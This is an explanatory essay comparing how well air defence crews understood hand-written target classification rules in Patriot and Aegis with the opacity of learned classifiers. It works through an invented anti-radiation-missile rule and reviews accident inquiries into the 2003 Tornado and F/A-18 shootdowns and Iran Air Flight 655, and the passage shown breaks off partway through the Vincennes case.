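# Did operators understand hand-coded weapons automation better than they could understand learned classifiers?

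## How weapons classify targets by written rules and by learned models

An air defence system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, and shoots down those that threaten the force or place it protects. Computers have done part of this work since the late 1950s, when a network called SAGE directed the air defence of the continental United States. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), SAGE used data from many radars to build a record of each reported target and showed its operators which defences could reach it. Two later American systems, Aegis at sea (1983) and Patriot on land (1984), sort targets by rules that people wrote in advance and can fire based on the result without waiting for an order.

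With machine learning, engineers fit a model to labelled examples instead of writing the classification rule themselves. Critics argue that this brings a new danger into weapons, because nobody can read how the fitted model reaches its answer. They assume that somebody could read the older rules, and often that the operators could. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley looks back on more than 35 years with Patriot and objects that newcomers write about weapons automation as if it were recent, when the armed forces have decades of experience with it, some of it bad. How much of the danger is new depends on how well crews understood the older rules, which is a question of fact.

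### From radar echo to track

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 400 microseconds comes from an object 60 kilometres away (the pulse has covered 120 kilometres, out and back). The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing and its angle above the horizon, and the computer calculates the object's height from its range and that angle.

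One echo gives only a position. The computer stores it, searches the next echoes for one close to where the object should have moved, and links the two. After several matches, it can calculate the object's speed and heading and predict its next position, which it corrects with each new echo. This running record is called a track. Operators see it as a symbol on a screen with numbers beside it, and all later steps use it. Tracks can be wrong. Two aircraft flying close together may merge into one track, a few missed echoes may split one aircraft into two tracks, and Hawley describes a "ballistic missile" on a Patriot screen that was only radar interference.

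*U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020) lists the steps in order: watch the airspace, detect an object, track and identify it, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess the result. Tracking and identifying an object includes two judgements, which Hawley phrases as "What is it? Whose is it?" Classification determines what kind of object the track represents, such as a cruise missile or a fighter, and identification determines whether the object is friendly or hostile.

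The Army's definitions do not fully separate an object's kind from its side. The Army treats classification as a task within identification, and it includes nationality among the features that classification should establish, along with type, model and variant. It also lists a further task, discrimination, which separates real objects from decoys. It is still useful to separate kind from side, because they rest on different evidence. The evidence for an object's kind is largely how it moves and how it reflects radar. The most direct evidence for its side comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station sends a coded radio query and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers with the right code.

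A correct reply to an IFF query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is weak evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may have failed, the crew may have switched it off, or the equipment that sends the query may be faulty. The Army therefore accepts other grounds for a positive identification, including visual recognition and the target's electronic emissions. Missiles do not carry transponders that answer IFF queries, so if the computer wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, the missing reply no longer looks odd, and the error can lead to the aircraft being identified as hostile.

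### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot protects ground forces and other important sites against aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page by CSIS, another Washington think tank. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where an officer authorises fire and an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on the soldier's job. At the battalion, one level up, a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles that show the state of all the batteries, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*. The software evaluates every track, identifies hostile and threatening targets, ranks them for engagement and shows the result to the operators. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement.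 In automatic mode, it fires on qualifying tracks unless an operator overrides the engagement or places a single track on "engage hold". An older U.S. Army manual, apparently from 1987, also lists separate automatic and manual modes for identification. A crew that authorises each engagement itself may therefore still be relying on the computer's identification of the target.

Aegis does a similar job for the U.S. Navy. Its cruisers and destroyers protect aircraft carriers and amphibious ships against air, surface and underwater threats, and against some ballistic missiles. The radar can automatically detect and track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A central computer system merges the data from the ship's sensors into one track file. The crew works at consoles in the combat information centre, where a tactical action officer directs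 the fight for the captain and others watch the air picture. Operators usually select the weapon, and the computer then calculates the timing and the point of intercept, according to Watermolen's *The shield of the fleet* (2025). This is semi-automatic operation in the sense used for Patriot. Aegis can also react fully automatically. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, explains that operators control the programs with doctrine statements, which set automatic actions for targets that meet stated conditions. Some of the rules on an Aegis ship therefore come from the crew, and others come with the software.

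One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the logic was too "brittle" for this setting, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army at first told units to leave automatic mode off. It changed that policy after 1991, when Patriot was used against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley objects that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the logic while it runs.

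Crews now choose the mode partly by the class of the target. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, cites an Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, they may use either mode and typically use the automatic one. The computer's classification of a target therefore affects how much human judgement is applied before a launch. If the computer mislabels a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the system may fire on it without a person making that decision.

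### An invented rule and its learned counterpart

An anti-radiation missile homes on the radio emissions of a radar, which makes it a threat to the air defence battery itself. It tends to fly fast, come down steeply and point at the radar. A programmer could turn that description into a written rule with three conditions. Classify a track as an anti-radiation missile if

- its speed is at least 250 metres per second,
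- its path slopes down at 10 degrees or more, and
- its heading lies within 5 degrees of the direct line to the radar.

The rule, all the targets and the weights given later are invented, since the real Patriot criteria are not public. The invented criteria are "wide", the word a minister used for the real ones in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, when reporting on the Tornado jet that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

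A missile diving at 35 degrees and 700 metres per second, 1 degree off the direct line, easily meets all three conditions. A friendly jet returning to an airfield beside the radar also meets them if it descends at 12 degrees and 270 metres per second, with its heading 3 degrees off the line. The computer then gives both tracks the same label.

Anyone who reads the rule can see why it classifies the jet as a missile. The jet only narrowly meets the speed and slope criteria, and it would no longer qualify if its pilot eased the descent to 9 degrees. The reader can also think of other harmless objects that would qualify, and can notice what the rule leaves out, such as the IFF reply and the size of the radar echo. But understanding the rule doesn't let the reader fix it without creating other errors. Raising the minimum speed to 300 metres per second would exclude the jet, but it would also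 exclude a real missile that had slowed to 280.

A small learned classifier can do the same job with the same three measurements. Engineers collect recorded tracks and label each one "anti-radiation missile" or "other". A program starts from arbitrary weights, calculates a probability for every track, compares the probabilities with the labels, and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the mismatch. It repeats this until further adjustment brings no gain. Suppose that it ends with

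score = −4 + (0.01 × speed) + (0.2 × descent angle) − (0.2 × degrees off the line)

and converts the score into a probability by the standard logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score above zero means a probability above one half, and the track then gets the label. The table adds a third target, a supersonic aircraft that flies level and straight towards the radar.

| Invented target | Speed (m/s) | Descent (degrees) | Off the line (degrees) | Written rule | Learned score | Learned probability |
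|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving missile | 700 | 35 | 1 | missile | 9.8 | over 0.99 |
| Descending jet | 270 | 12 | 3 | missile | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Level supersonic aircraft | 500 | 0 | 0 | other | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The fitting procedure derived the figure 0.2 from the data, without an engineer choosing it, but it is still easy to interpret. One extra degree of descent counts for as much as 20 extra metres per second of speed. The descending jet gets 2.7 points for speed and 2.4 for descent, and loses 0.6 for its heading. After the constant −4 is included, its score is just above the threshold. The level aircraft shows how the formula differs from the written rule. The rule never classifies a target as a missile unless it is descending, whereas the learned formula can do so if the target is fast enough. An engineer with the four numbers could find this weakness before any such aircraft flew,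 but an operator who had learned only that "missiles dive" would not expect it.

So a learned model can be legible, but size and the kind of input can make it harder to read. Suppose the classifier works from raw infrared pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, so its input is 40,000 brightness values instead of three measurements. A neural network might feed them to 1,000 units, each with its own weight for every pixel, for a total of 40 million weights in the first layer alone. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on until the last layer produces a probability for each class. Most networks for images reuse weights across the picture, which reduces the number of weights without making them much easier to read. The weights are fitted on the same principle as before.

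The network's weights can't be interpreted in the same way. In the small formula, every weight belongs to a quantity with a meaning, such as speed. The brightness of pixel 17,204 has no such meaning, because that pixel may show the nose of an aircraft in one picture and empty sky in the next. The units in the middle layers have no roles assigned by an engineer; they respond to whatever patterns happened to reduce the error during fitting. Since a unit passes on nothing when its total is negative, a given weight may matter a great deal for one picture and not at all for another. The weights therefore don't show how much of one input offsets a change in another, as the small formula's weights do for degrees and metres per second. An engineer can print all 40 million weights and, given enough years, redo every multiplication by hand, but would still have no short explanation of why the network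 classified a certain picture as "missile" or of which other pictures it will misclassify.

Engineers can test such a network instead, but a test covers only the cases somebody put into it. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whom Atherton quotes, warns that a battlefield will always vary more than the sample of data engineers use to build and check a system. A careful reader of the written rule can find the case of the descending jet by thinking about the three conditions, but a test of the network will reveal it only if somebody includes a picture of that jet, or something close enough to it.

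A weapon may also combine the two methods. Watermolen writes that machine learning now speeds up radar processing for Aegis by filtering out environmental noise, but doesn't name a ship or software version that uses it. A learned filter like this could run before a written rule. Even a plainly worded rule would then be applied to tracks that had passed through a model nobody can read.

The comparison between old and new automation therefore depends on whether the operators of Patriot and Aegis knew the written rules well enough to tell when a label was likely to be wrong, and whether anyone, including the engineers who built a learned classifier, could know its rules.

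## What it means for an operator to understand a classifier

People can understand a classifier in different ways. One operator can recite the three conditions of the invented rule. Another can't, but has learned over many watches which friendly aircraft it mislabels. An engineer who has the source code but has never sat at a console knows something different. A claim that crews "understood" the old rules, or that "nobody" can read a learned model, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the person is and what they can do.

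### Opacity relative to a person

Philosophers of science met this problem in physics, where researchers rely on computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that such simulations raise new questions for the philosophy of science, and he coined the term "epistemic opacity" for one of them. As the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases the idea, a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps from a known input to the output in time.

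Because this definition includes a person and a deadline, the same calculation can be opaque to an operator with 20 seconds and clear to an engineer with a month. *Extending Ourselves*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Humphreys's book of the same name, gives two ways in which opacity arises: the computation runs too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm links the inputs to the outputs. Speed affects every computer, including one that only checks three written conditions on a hundred tracks. The lack of an explicit algorithm comes closer to describing a neural network, but the network's arithmetic is explicit and only a short, meaningful rule is missing.

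Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. An owner may keep the workings secret, a person with access to the code may lack the technical training to read it, or the model may be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even a trained reader with full access can't follow it. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity, but treats her third kind as a variant of Humphreys's idea and agrees that the right policy depends on the source. All three sources can affect the same operator. The armed forces may leave the classification criteria out of the crew's manual, the operator may be unable to read the source code, and the software may contain a neural network.

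People also need explanations for different purposes. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) offers a framework for explaining learned models that starts from what different stakeholders need. In air defence, an operator wants to know whether to stop the current engagement, an engineer what to change, and an accident investigator which part failed. A complete printout of the code might satisfy the engineer but would be useless to the operator.

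Operator opacity means that the person at the console can't say why the system gave an output or when it is likely to be wrong. Designer opacity means that even the people who built the system, with full access to it, can't say why it gave an output. If the Army wrote the invented rule but never told its crews the three conditions, there would be operator opacity without designer opacity.

### Five abilities and how to test them

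"Understanding" is still too broad a term, because an operator may understand a classifier in some ways and not in others. The table divides understanding into five abilities and applies each to the invented rule and to the friendly jet that the rule mislabels.

| Ability | Test | A passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Ask for the conditions from memory | At least 250 m/s, descending at 10 degrees or more, within 5 degrees of the line to the radar |
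| Predict an output | Show the measurements of an unlabelled track and ask what label the computer will give | 270 m/s, 12 degrees, 3 degrees off the line: "missile" |
| Know when the system fails | Show labelled tracks and the surrounding situation, and ask how likely each label is to be right | The label is doubtful, because friendly jets descend to an airfield beside the radar |
| Explain one output in time to act | Ask why a track has its label while a simulated engagement is running | It qualifies by only 20 m/s and 2 degrees |
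| Trace an output afterwards | Provide the recordings and the code, ask for the cause, and check the answer by running the software again | At a descent of 9 degrees, the label changes to "other" |

These abilities are only loosely ordered, since a person can have one without those listed above it. The ability to state the rule is the easiest to test and the least informative. An operator may have memorised the figure of 250 metres per second without realising that a friendly jet can fly faster.

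A test of prediction must include tracks near the limits of the rule. Suppose an operator knows only that "missiles dive" and expects the label "missile" for every track that descends at 10 degrees or more. Given 50 diving missiles and 50 airliners in level flight, this operator predicts all 100 labels correctly. If the examiner adds 20 aircraft that descend at 12 degrees but fly slower than 250 metres per second, the operator gets all 20 wrong, and the score falls to 83 per cent. Researchers call the ability to predict a classifier's labels simulatability, and experiments have measured it for written rules and learned models.

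An operator may also predict well without knowing any rule. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood writes that he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his dog Buddy and knows from each what the dog is about to do. He relies partly on cues that he can't put into words, and he doubts that a written description would help a stranger much. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British arms policy organisation, also puts prediction ahead of technical knowledge. He thinks users need to know what falls within a weapon's target profile, the set of things it will treat as targets, but don't need to know how to program the weapon.

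An operator can predict the computer's label without knowing whether the label is right. An operator who correctly expects the computer to call the descending jet a missile still has to realise that it is a jet, which requires knowing what else is flying. Suppose the rule correctly labels 99 per cent of real missiles and wrongly labels 1 per cent of everything else as missiles. If one in ten of 100,000 tracks is a missile, the computer gives the "missile" label to 9,900 of the 10,000 missiles and to 900 other objects, so about 92 per cent of those labels are right. If only one track in a thousand is a missile, the computer labels 99 missiles and 999 other objects, and about 9 per cent of the labels are right. The rule is the same in both cases, so studying its three conditions would not reveal the difference. The same arithmetic applies to a learned classifier.

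High average accuracy can hide this problem. In their U.S. Naval Institute essay *Artificial Intelligence*, Jatho and Kroll (2022) imagine a targeting system that is right 98 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 88 per cent for a trained person. They ask whether operators under fire will question such a system, and whether those operators can learn anything about their own situation from its better average. A good test would therefore compare the operator's confidence with the results, case by case. When an operator rates labels as 90 per cent likely to be right, about nine in ten of them should be right.

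An operator's ability to explain an output in time depends heavily on the display. A track moving at 270 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 74 seconds, and one moving at 700 metres per second covers that distance in 29. Within that time, the operator has to notice the label, compare three measurements with three limits, look for an IFF reply and decide. If the screen doesn't show the descent angle, even an operator who knows the rule can't say why the track has its label. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, defines explainability as the operator's ability to understand why the system made its decision.

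Davidovic also warns that oversight can be an illusion even when the operator has an explanation and enough time. In her invented example, test staff distrust a targeting system whenever an object that only resembles a school bus appears beside the target. The developers remove the distracting information from the display, and the staff then accept the system's correct answers more often. Each such change may raise accuracy, but it also adjusts both the display and the people using it towards agreement with the system. An operator who accepts every label will do very well when the labels are correct, so an examiner has to include wrong labels in the simulation and check whether the operator rejects them.

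The last ability, tracing an output afterwards, mostly concerns engineers and investigators. They have no deadline and can change one value at a time and run the software again. They may also find that the computer applied the rule correctly to a bad measurement. If the radar measured the jet's descent as 12 degrees while the jet's own recorder shows 8, for example, the engineers need to repair the tracking software rather than the rule.

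### The argument that operator opacity is old

Those who doubt that learned classifiers bring a new problem for operators can argue as follows.

1. During an engagement, the operator is the person who can stop a mistake, so the operator's understanding matters more than the designer's.
2. Operators of hand-coded systems often couldn't say why a track had its label or when the label was likely to be wrong.
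3. For them, the written rule was as much a black box as a learned classifier would be.
4. The armed forces used these systems for decades anyway, and controlled the risk through testing, training and procedure.
5. They can control learned classifiers in the same way, so learning adds no new problem at the console.

The claim about crews is empirical, and the natural evidence for it is the record of air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) draws lessons from that record for the debate on autonomous weapons. Its cases include the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down and Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed in 1988 with 290 people aboard.

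Jatho and Kroll give a technical reason to expect continuity between hand-coded and learned systems. Automated target recognition, they write, applies patterns that are "either programmed or extracted from data analysis", and it still produces an answer when no known pattern fits. The invented rule, too, will give one of two labels to a kind of aircraft its programmer never imagined, with nothing on the screen to indicate that the case is new. They also point to half a century of automation in aviation and industry, in which people lost track of what a machine was doing or stopped looking for evidence against its answer, failures that can occur without machine learning.

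Wood makes the most developed case that operators can do without explanations. He argues that if soldiers can reliably predict when a weapon will work and when it won't, they can use it responsibly without knowing why. He compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general, but the handler who trained with a particular dog will better predict what it does. Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example from Rudin (2019) in which an image classifier produced two maps of a dog photograph, one marking the parts that supported the label "Siberian husky" and the other marking the parts that supported "transverse flute". The maps looked almost the same, so a person who trusted such a map could find support for an absurd answer.

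On Wood's account, then, explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or repair its faults. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) reached a similar conclusion about the techniques it examined. According to its report, as quoted by We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, the techniques are useful mainly for finding bugs, and only more research can show whether they help users understand the system correctly.

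John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Wood likewise notes that a commander can't know exactly what a soldier sent into an unfamiliar place will do. This comparison with people can be used to defend any opaque machine, old or new, but it doesn't show whether Patriot crews knew the rules their system followed.

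Wood argues that most older weapons raised no question of explainability because they used clear criteria such as speed and heading. He allows that the systems aboard the Vincennes were "likely practically opaque", meaning too complex for people to follow in practice, though not in principle. Yet he denies that a lack of understanding caused the shootdown, and blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad coordination between units. His diagnosis depends on a narrow meaning of "understanding", because overconfidence is a failure to know when a system goes wrong, which is one of the five abilities. And if Aegis was practically opaque to its crew in 1988, it did not help them that an engineer elsewhere could have explained it.

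### What learning may add

Someone who thinks learned classifiers pose a new problem can accept everything said about the crews and still object that learning removes a source of help. An engineer can print the invented rule's three conditions on a card for an operator who doesn't know them, but nobody can do that for the network with 40 million weights. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, claims more generally that many AI systems are opaque even to their developers. Wood accepts a distinction between systems that people can't follow in practice and systems, such as deep neural networks, that he thinks may be opaque in principle because even the designer can't fully track what they have learned.

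*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is often a starting point for this debate. It treats predictability and understandability as separate properties and discusses how much of each a given use of a weapon requires. According to the summary *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, the report examines the role of both properties before, during and after use, and recommends standard metrics for grading them.

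The report supports the claim of novelty less directly than its title suggests. Holland Michel defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people know without seeing the process between them. By that definition, a system with written criteria would be a black box to a crew that had never learned them. He also writes that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to some degree, because they meet situations that their operators can't foresee. For example, nobody can say in advance which turns a drone will take when it maps a network of tunnels, even if the drone is exceptionally reliable.

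Wood replies that the same is true of a fully determinate computer program, and that what matters is whether people can predict its output for a given input. That is a useful test, but the two kinds of classifier differ on it. An operator who knows the three conditions can work out the label of a new track, while even the engineer has to run the network to label a new infrared picture, or guess from similar pictures.

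*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that weapons built on modern AI need to be regulated separately from conventional autonomous weapons, partly because they may misclassify targets in conditions they haven't encountered before. But hand-coded rules can misclassify targets too, as the descending jet shows. The paper's argument is therefore stronger if it concerns errors that nobody could have foreseen by reading the system's code, rather than all misclassifications.

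The difference is greater when an enemy deliberately tries to deceive the classifier. Jatho and Kroll, who stress continuity elsewhere, consider machine learning distinctly vulnerable to inputs that an enemy has designed to confuse it. An enemy who learned the invented rule could also exploit it, by programming missiles to descend at 9 degrees, but the defenders could read the rule, see the gap and watch for shallow approaches. An enemy might find by trial and error a pattern that changes the network's label, and the defenders would have no written rule in which to look for it.

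Whether a system's designers can explain its outcomes may matter legally, even when its operators cannot. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as "discriminating" if nobody can explain its outcome. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to discriminate between military targets and civilians. If the law required somebody to explain the outcome, the designer of a written rule could do so even when the crew could not.

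However, designers' difficulty in understanding their own systems may be older than its critics assume. In a discussion published by *Der Spiegel* in 1987, four years after Aegis entered service, the moderator remarked that complex operations are often impenetrable even to the programmers who wrote them, according to Eurozine. The computer scientist Klaus Haefner agreed that more and more systems were too complicated for people to picture properly. These were general remarks about software rather than findings about weapons, but they point to a weakness in the comparison, because a real air defence system contains far more than three conditions. Programmers may be able to read each line of a large program and still be surprised by how the whole program behaves.

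### Whether equal ignorance is the same problem

If a Patriot crew and the crew of a weapon with a learned classifier did equally badly on the same tests, the scores wouldn't show why each crew failed. Someone arguing for continuity would therefore be wrong to treat the equal scores as proof that learning had added nothing. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists several forms of ignorance about a weapon, including poor training, a failure to appreciate its capabilities and not understanding how it makes decisions. Burrell's three sources of opacity suggest different remedies. An army can end secrecy by giving crews the criteria, and can make up for a lack of technical training with a better course or a manual in plain language. Neither measure makes a large network understandable, so the choices there are to test it more, to use it only in conditions that tests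 have covered, or to replace it with a simpler model.

Equal ignorance may also count against both systems. Decades of military use of Patriot and Aegis don't show that any ignorance among their crews was harmless. Wood notes that critics of autonomous weapons rarely object to missile defences that can kill an aircraft's crew without human approval, and he thinks this is because such systems are defensive. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, offers other reasons why older systems have caused less concern: they stay in one place, their users are on site, and they look for simple kinds of target.

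The conditions that PAX describes could make up for an operator's poor grasp of the rule. A crew that knows the local air traffic is more likely to notice when a label makes no sense, whether it comes from a written rule or a network. Both kinds of classifier would lose that protection on a weapon that searches a wide area far from its user, so a long record of use near the crew is weak evidence about use elsewhere. If that record includes deaths that a better-informed operator could have prevented, it is more a reason to improve the old systems than to accept equally poor understanding of new ones.

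If hand-coded systems were already opaque to their operators, inquiries into Patriot and Aegis accidents should describe crews who didn't know which criteria had produced a label, or didn't know that a friendly aircraft could meet those criteria. Training studies should find courses that teach console procedures but little about how the system fails. In experiments, people should be poor at predicting how conventional automation will behave, and should do little better with written rules than with learned models once the rules are long and time is short. If crews did understand the written rules, they should predict the rules' results well and do clearly worse with learned models, and their accidents should have other causes, such as broken communications.

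Designer opacity needs separate evidence. If it is new with learned classifiers, engineers investigating an error in a hand-coded system should usually be able to name the criterion or line of code that caused it, while those investigating a learned classifier should often be able to say only how often it errs on similar inputs. If the 1987 complaint applies to weapons, investigators should have struggled to explain errors in the older software too.

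Even if both crews began with equally bad scores, a further experiment could show whether they had different reasons for not understanding their classifiers. Researchers would give each crew the best account of its classifier that the designers could write, allow the same time for training, and repeat the tests. If only the crew with the written rule improved, the reasons were different, and better instruction could help only that crew.

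## Accident inquiries into Patriot and Aegis

After an air defence crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can replay the recorded tracks and ask the crew what they saw and why they acted. Their inquiry is one of the few written records of what a crew knew when it made an error. Four cases have official findings that are at least partly public. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, within two weeks, an American F/A-18. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea in December 2024. All four crews were badly wrong about a track, but what they didn't know differed from case to case, and much of it had little to do with the computer's rules for sorting targets.

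### A label that followed the rules

On the night of 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710, the second aircraft of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF board of inquiry, records that the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. An IFF query brought no reply, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

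The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it started down towards the airfield. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The invented rule and its descending jet are a simplified version of this accident, but the real criteria also included the lack of an IFF reply. If the Tornado had answered in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, the computer would not have classified it as a missile.

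Because the criteria for the "missile" label included a missing IFF reply, an operator who saw the label, checked for a reply and found none was looking at evidence the computer had already used. Repeating the query would not help if the transponder had no power. An operator who didn't know the criteria would count the same evidence twice, while one who did could look for other evidence, such as whether a friendly aircraft was due on that route. The board's summary does not state whether the Patriot crew knew that the criteria included a missing reply.

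The board's report is more definite about the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their courses covered generic threats rather than false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The crew had about one minute to decide. The board judged that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Whether or not the crew could recite the criteria, nobody had prepared them for a friendly aircraft that met every one. Of the five abilities, the one they most clearly lacked was knowing when the system fails.

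The Army understandably trained them that way, because a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and be killed if it waits to see whether the label will change. A crew can reasonably wait only if it has some idea of how often the label is false and how quickly a false label tends to correct itself, which it would learn by training on false alarms.

The battery also lacked most of the outside help that might have made up for poor knowledge of the criteria. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The poor connection may also be why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF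 that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though Mode 1 might also have failed if the Tornado's transponder had lost all power.

The Tornado's crew had a similar problem with their own equipment. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and an RAF Regiment missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended modifying the warning to appear for every type of failure, and checking IFF with a control authority after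 every take-off.

American and British officials differed over how much the failed transponder mattered. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, with the classification criteria first, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because transponders fail in wartime, and anyone who writes a rule that treats a missing signal as a sign of a missile should expect some aircraft without a signal to be friendly.

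### Launchers at "ready" in automatic mode

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 from the carrier Kitty Hawk over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command and Hawley, whom the Army later asked to study its Patriot crews, disagree about what the computer had misclassified. According to Central Command, it classified the jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the jet happened to be where the interceptors searched for that target.

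In Hawley's version, the officers who directed the battalion saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". They meant this as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at the track as soon as the launchers were ready.

The order had this effect because the crew controlled two settings that worked together: the launcher state (standby or ready) and the engagement mode (semi-automatic or automatic). With the launchers in standby, the system could not fire in either mode, so a crew could spend hours in automatic mode without seeing it do anything unusual. Bringing the launchers to ready in semi-automatic mode only shortened the delay before a later order to fire, but in automatic mode, with a qualifying track already on the screen, it removed the last obstacle to a launch. Human-factors engineers call this a mode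 error, which means doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

A card listing the criteria for ballistic missiles would have been little help to this crew. If Hawley is right, the false track met the criteria, so an operator checking it against the card would have found a match. The operator needed to know that interference could produce such a track, and whoever gave the order needed to predict what the system would do next. That prediction concerned the firing logic, which people had also written by hand, rather than the rule that assigned the label. If Central Command's version is right, the gap in the crew's knowledge looks more like the one in the Tornado case, since they would have needed to know that a friendly jet could be mistaken for a ballistic missile.

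The two versions also call for different repairs. A false track comes from how the radar and tracking software handle interference, and tighter criteria for ballistic missiles might not prevent it. If a jet met those criteria, the criteria were at fault. Written rules are supposed to be easy to trace after an accident, yet two well-informed accounts differ on which fault occurred. The disagreement may owe more to decisions about what to publish than to difficulty in reading the recordings.

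### A climbing airliner reported as descending

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, and his *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used tapes from the ship's computers. The tapes showed an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off, stayed in its airway and sent a civilian IFF code, but several of the crew in the combat information centre believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

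The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with an IFF reply. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft reported a code in Mode 2, a military mode, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes held no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty thought the sailor had probably set his console to accept replies from a small area around the airliner while it was still close to Bandar Abbas. That area did not move with the airliner, so the sailor could have picked up a reply from a military plane on or near the airfield and attributed it to the airliner. To avoid the mistake, he needed to know or remember how his console selected replies. The label "F-14" did not come from a classification rule in the computer.

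The ship's computer had also changed the aircraft's track number. The Vincennes first tracked it as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, which shared its radar data with the cruiser, tracked it as 4131. When the software matched the two records, it kept 4131. Some later analysts say the network then gave 4474 to a distant American aircraft that was descending. If so, anyone on the Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the one the ship was tracking.

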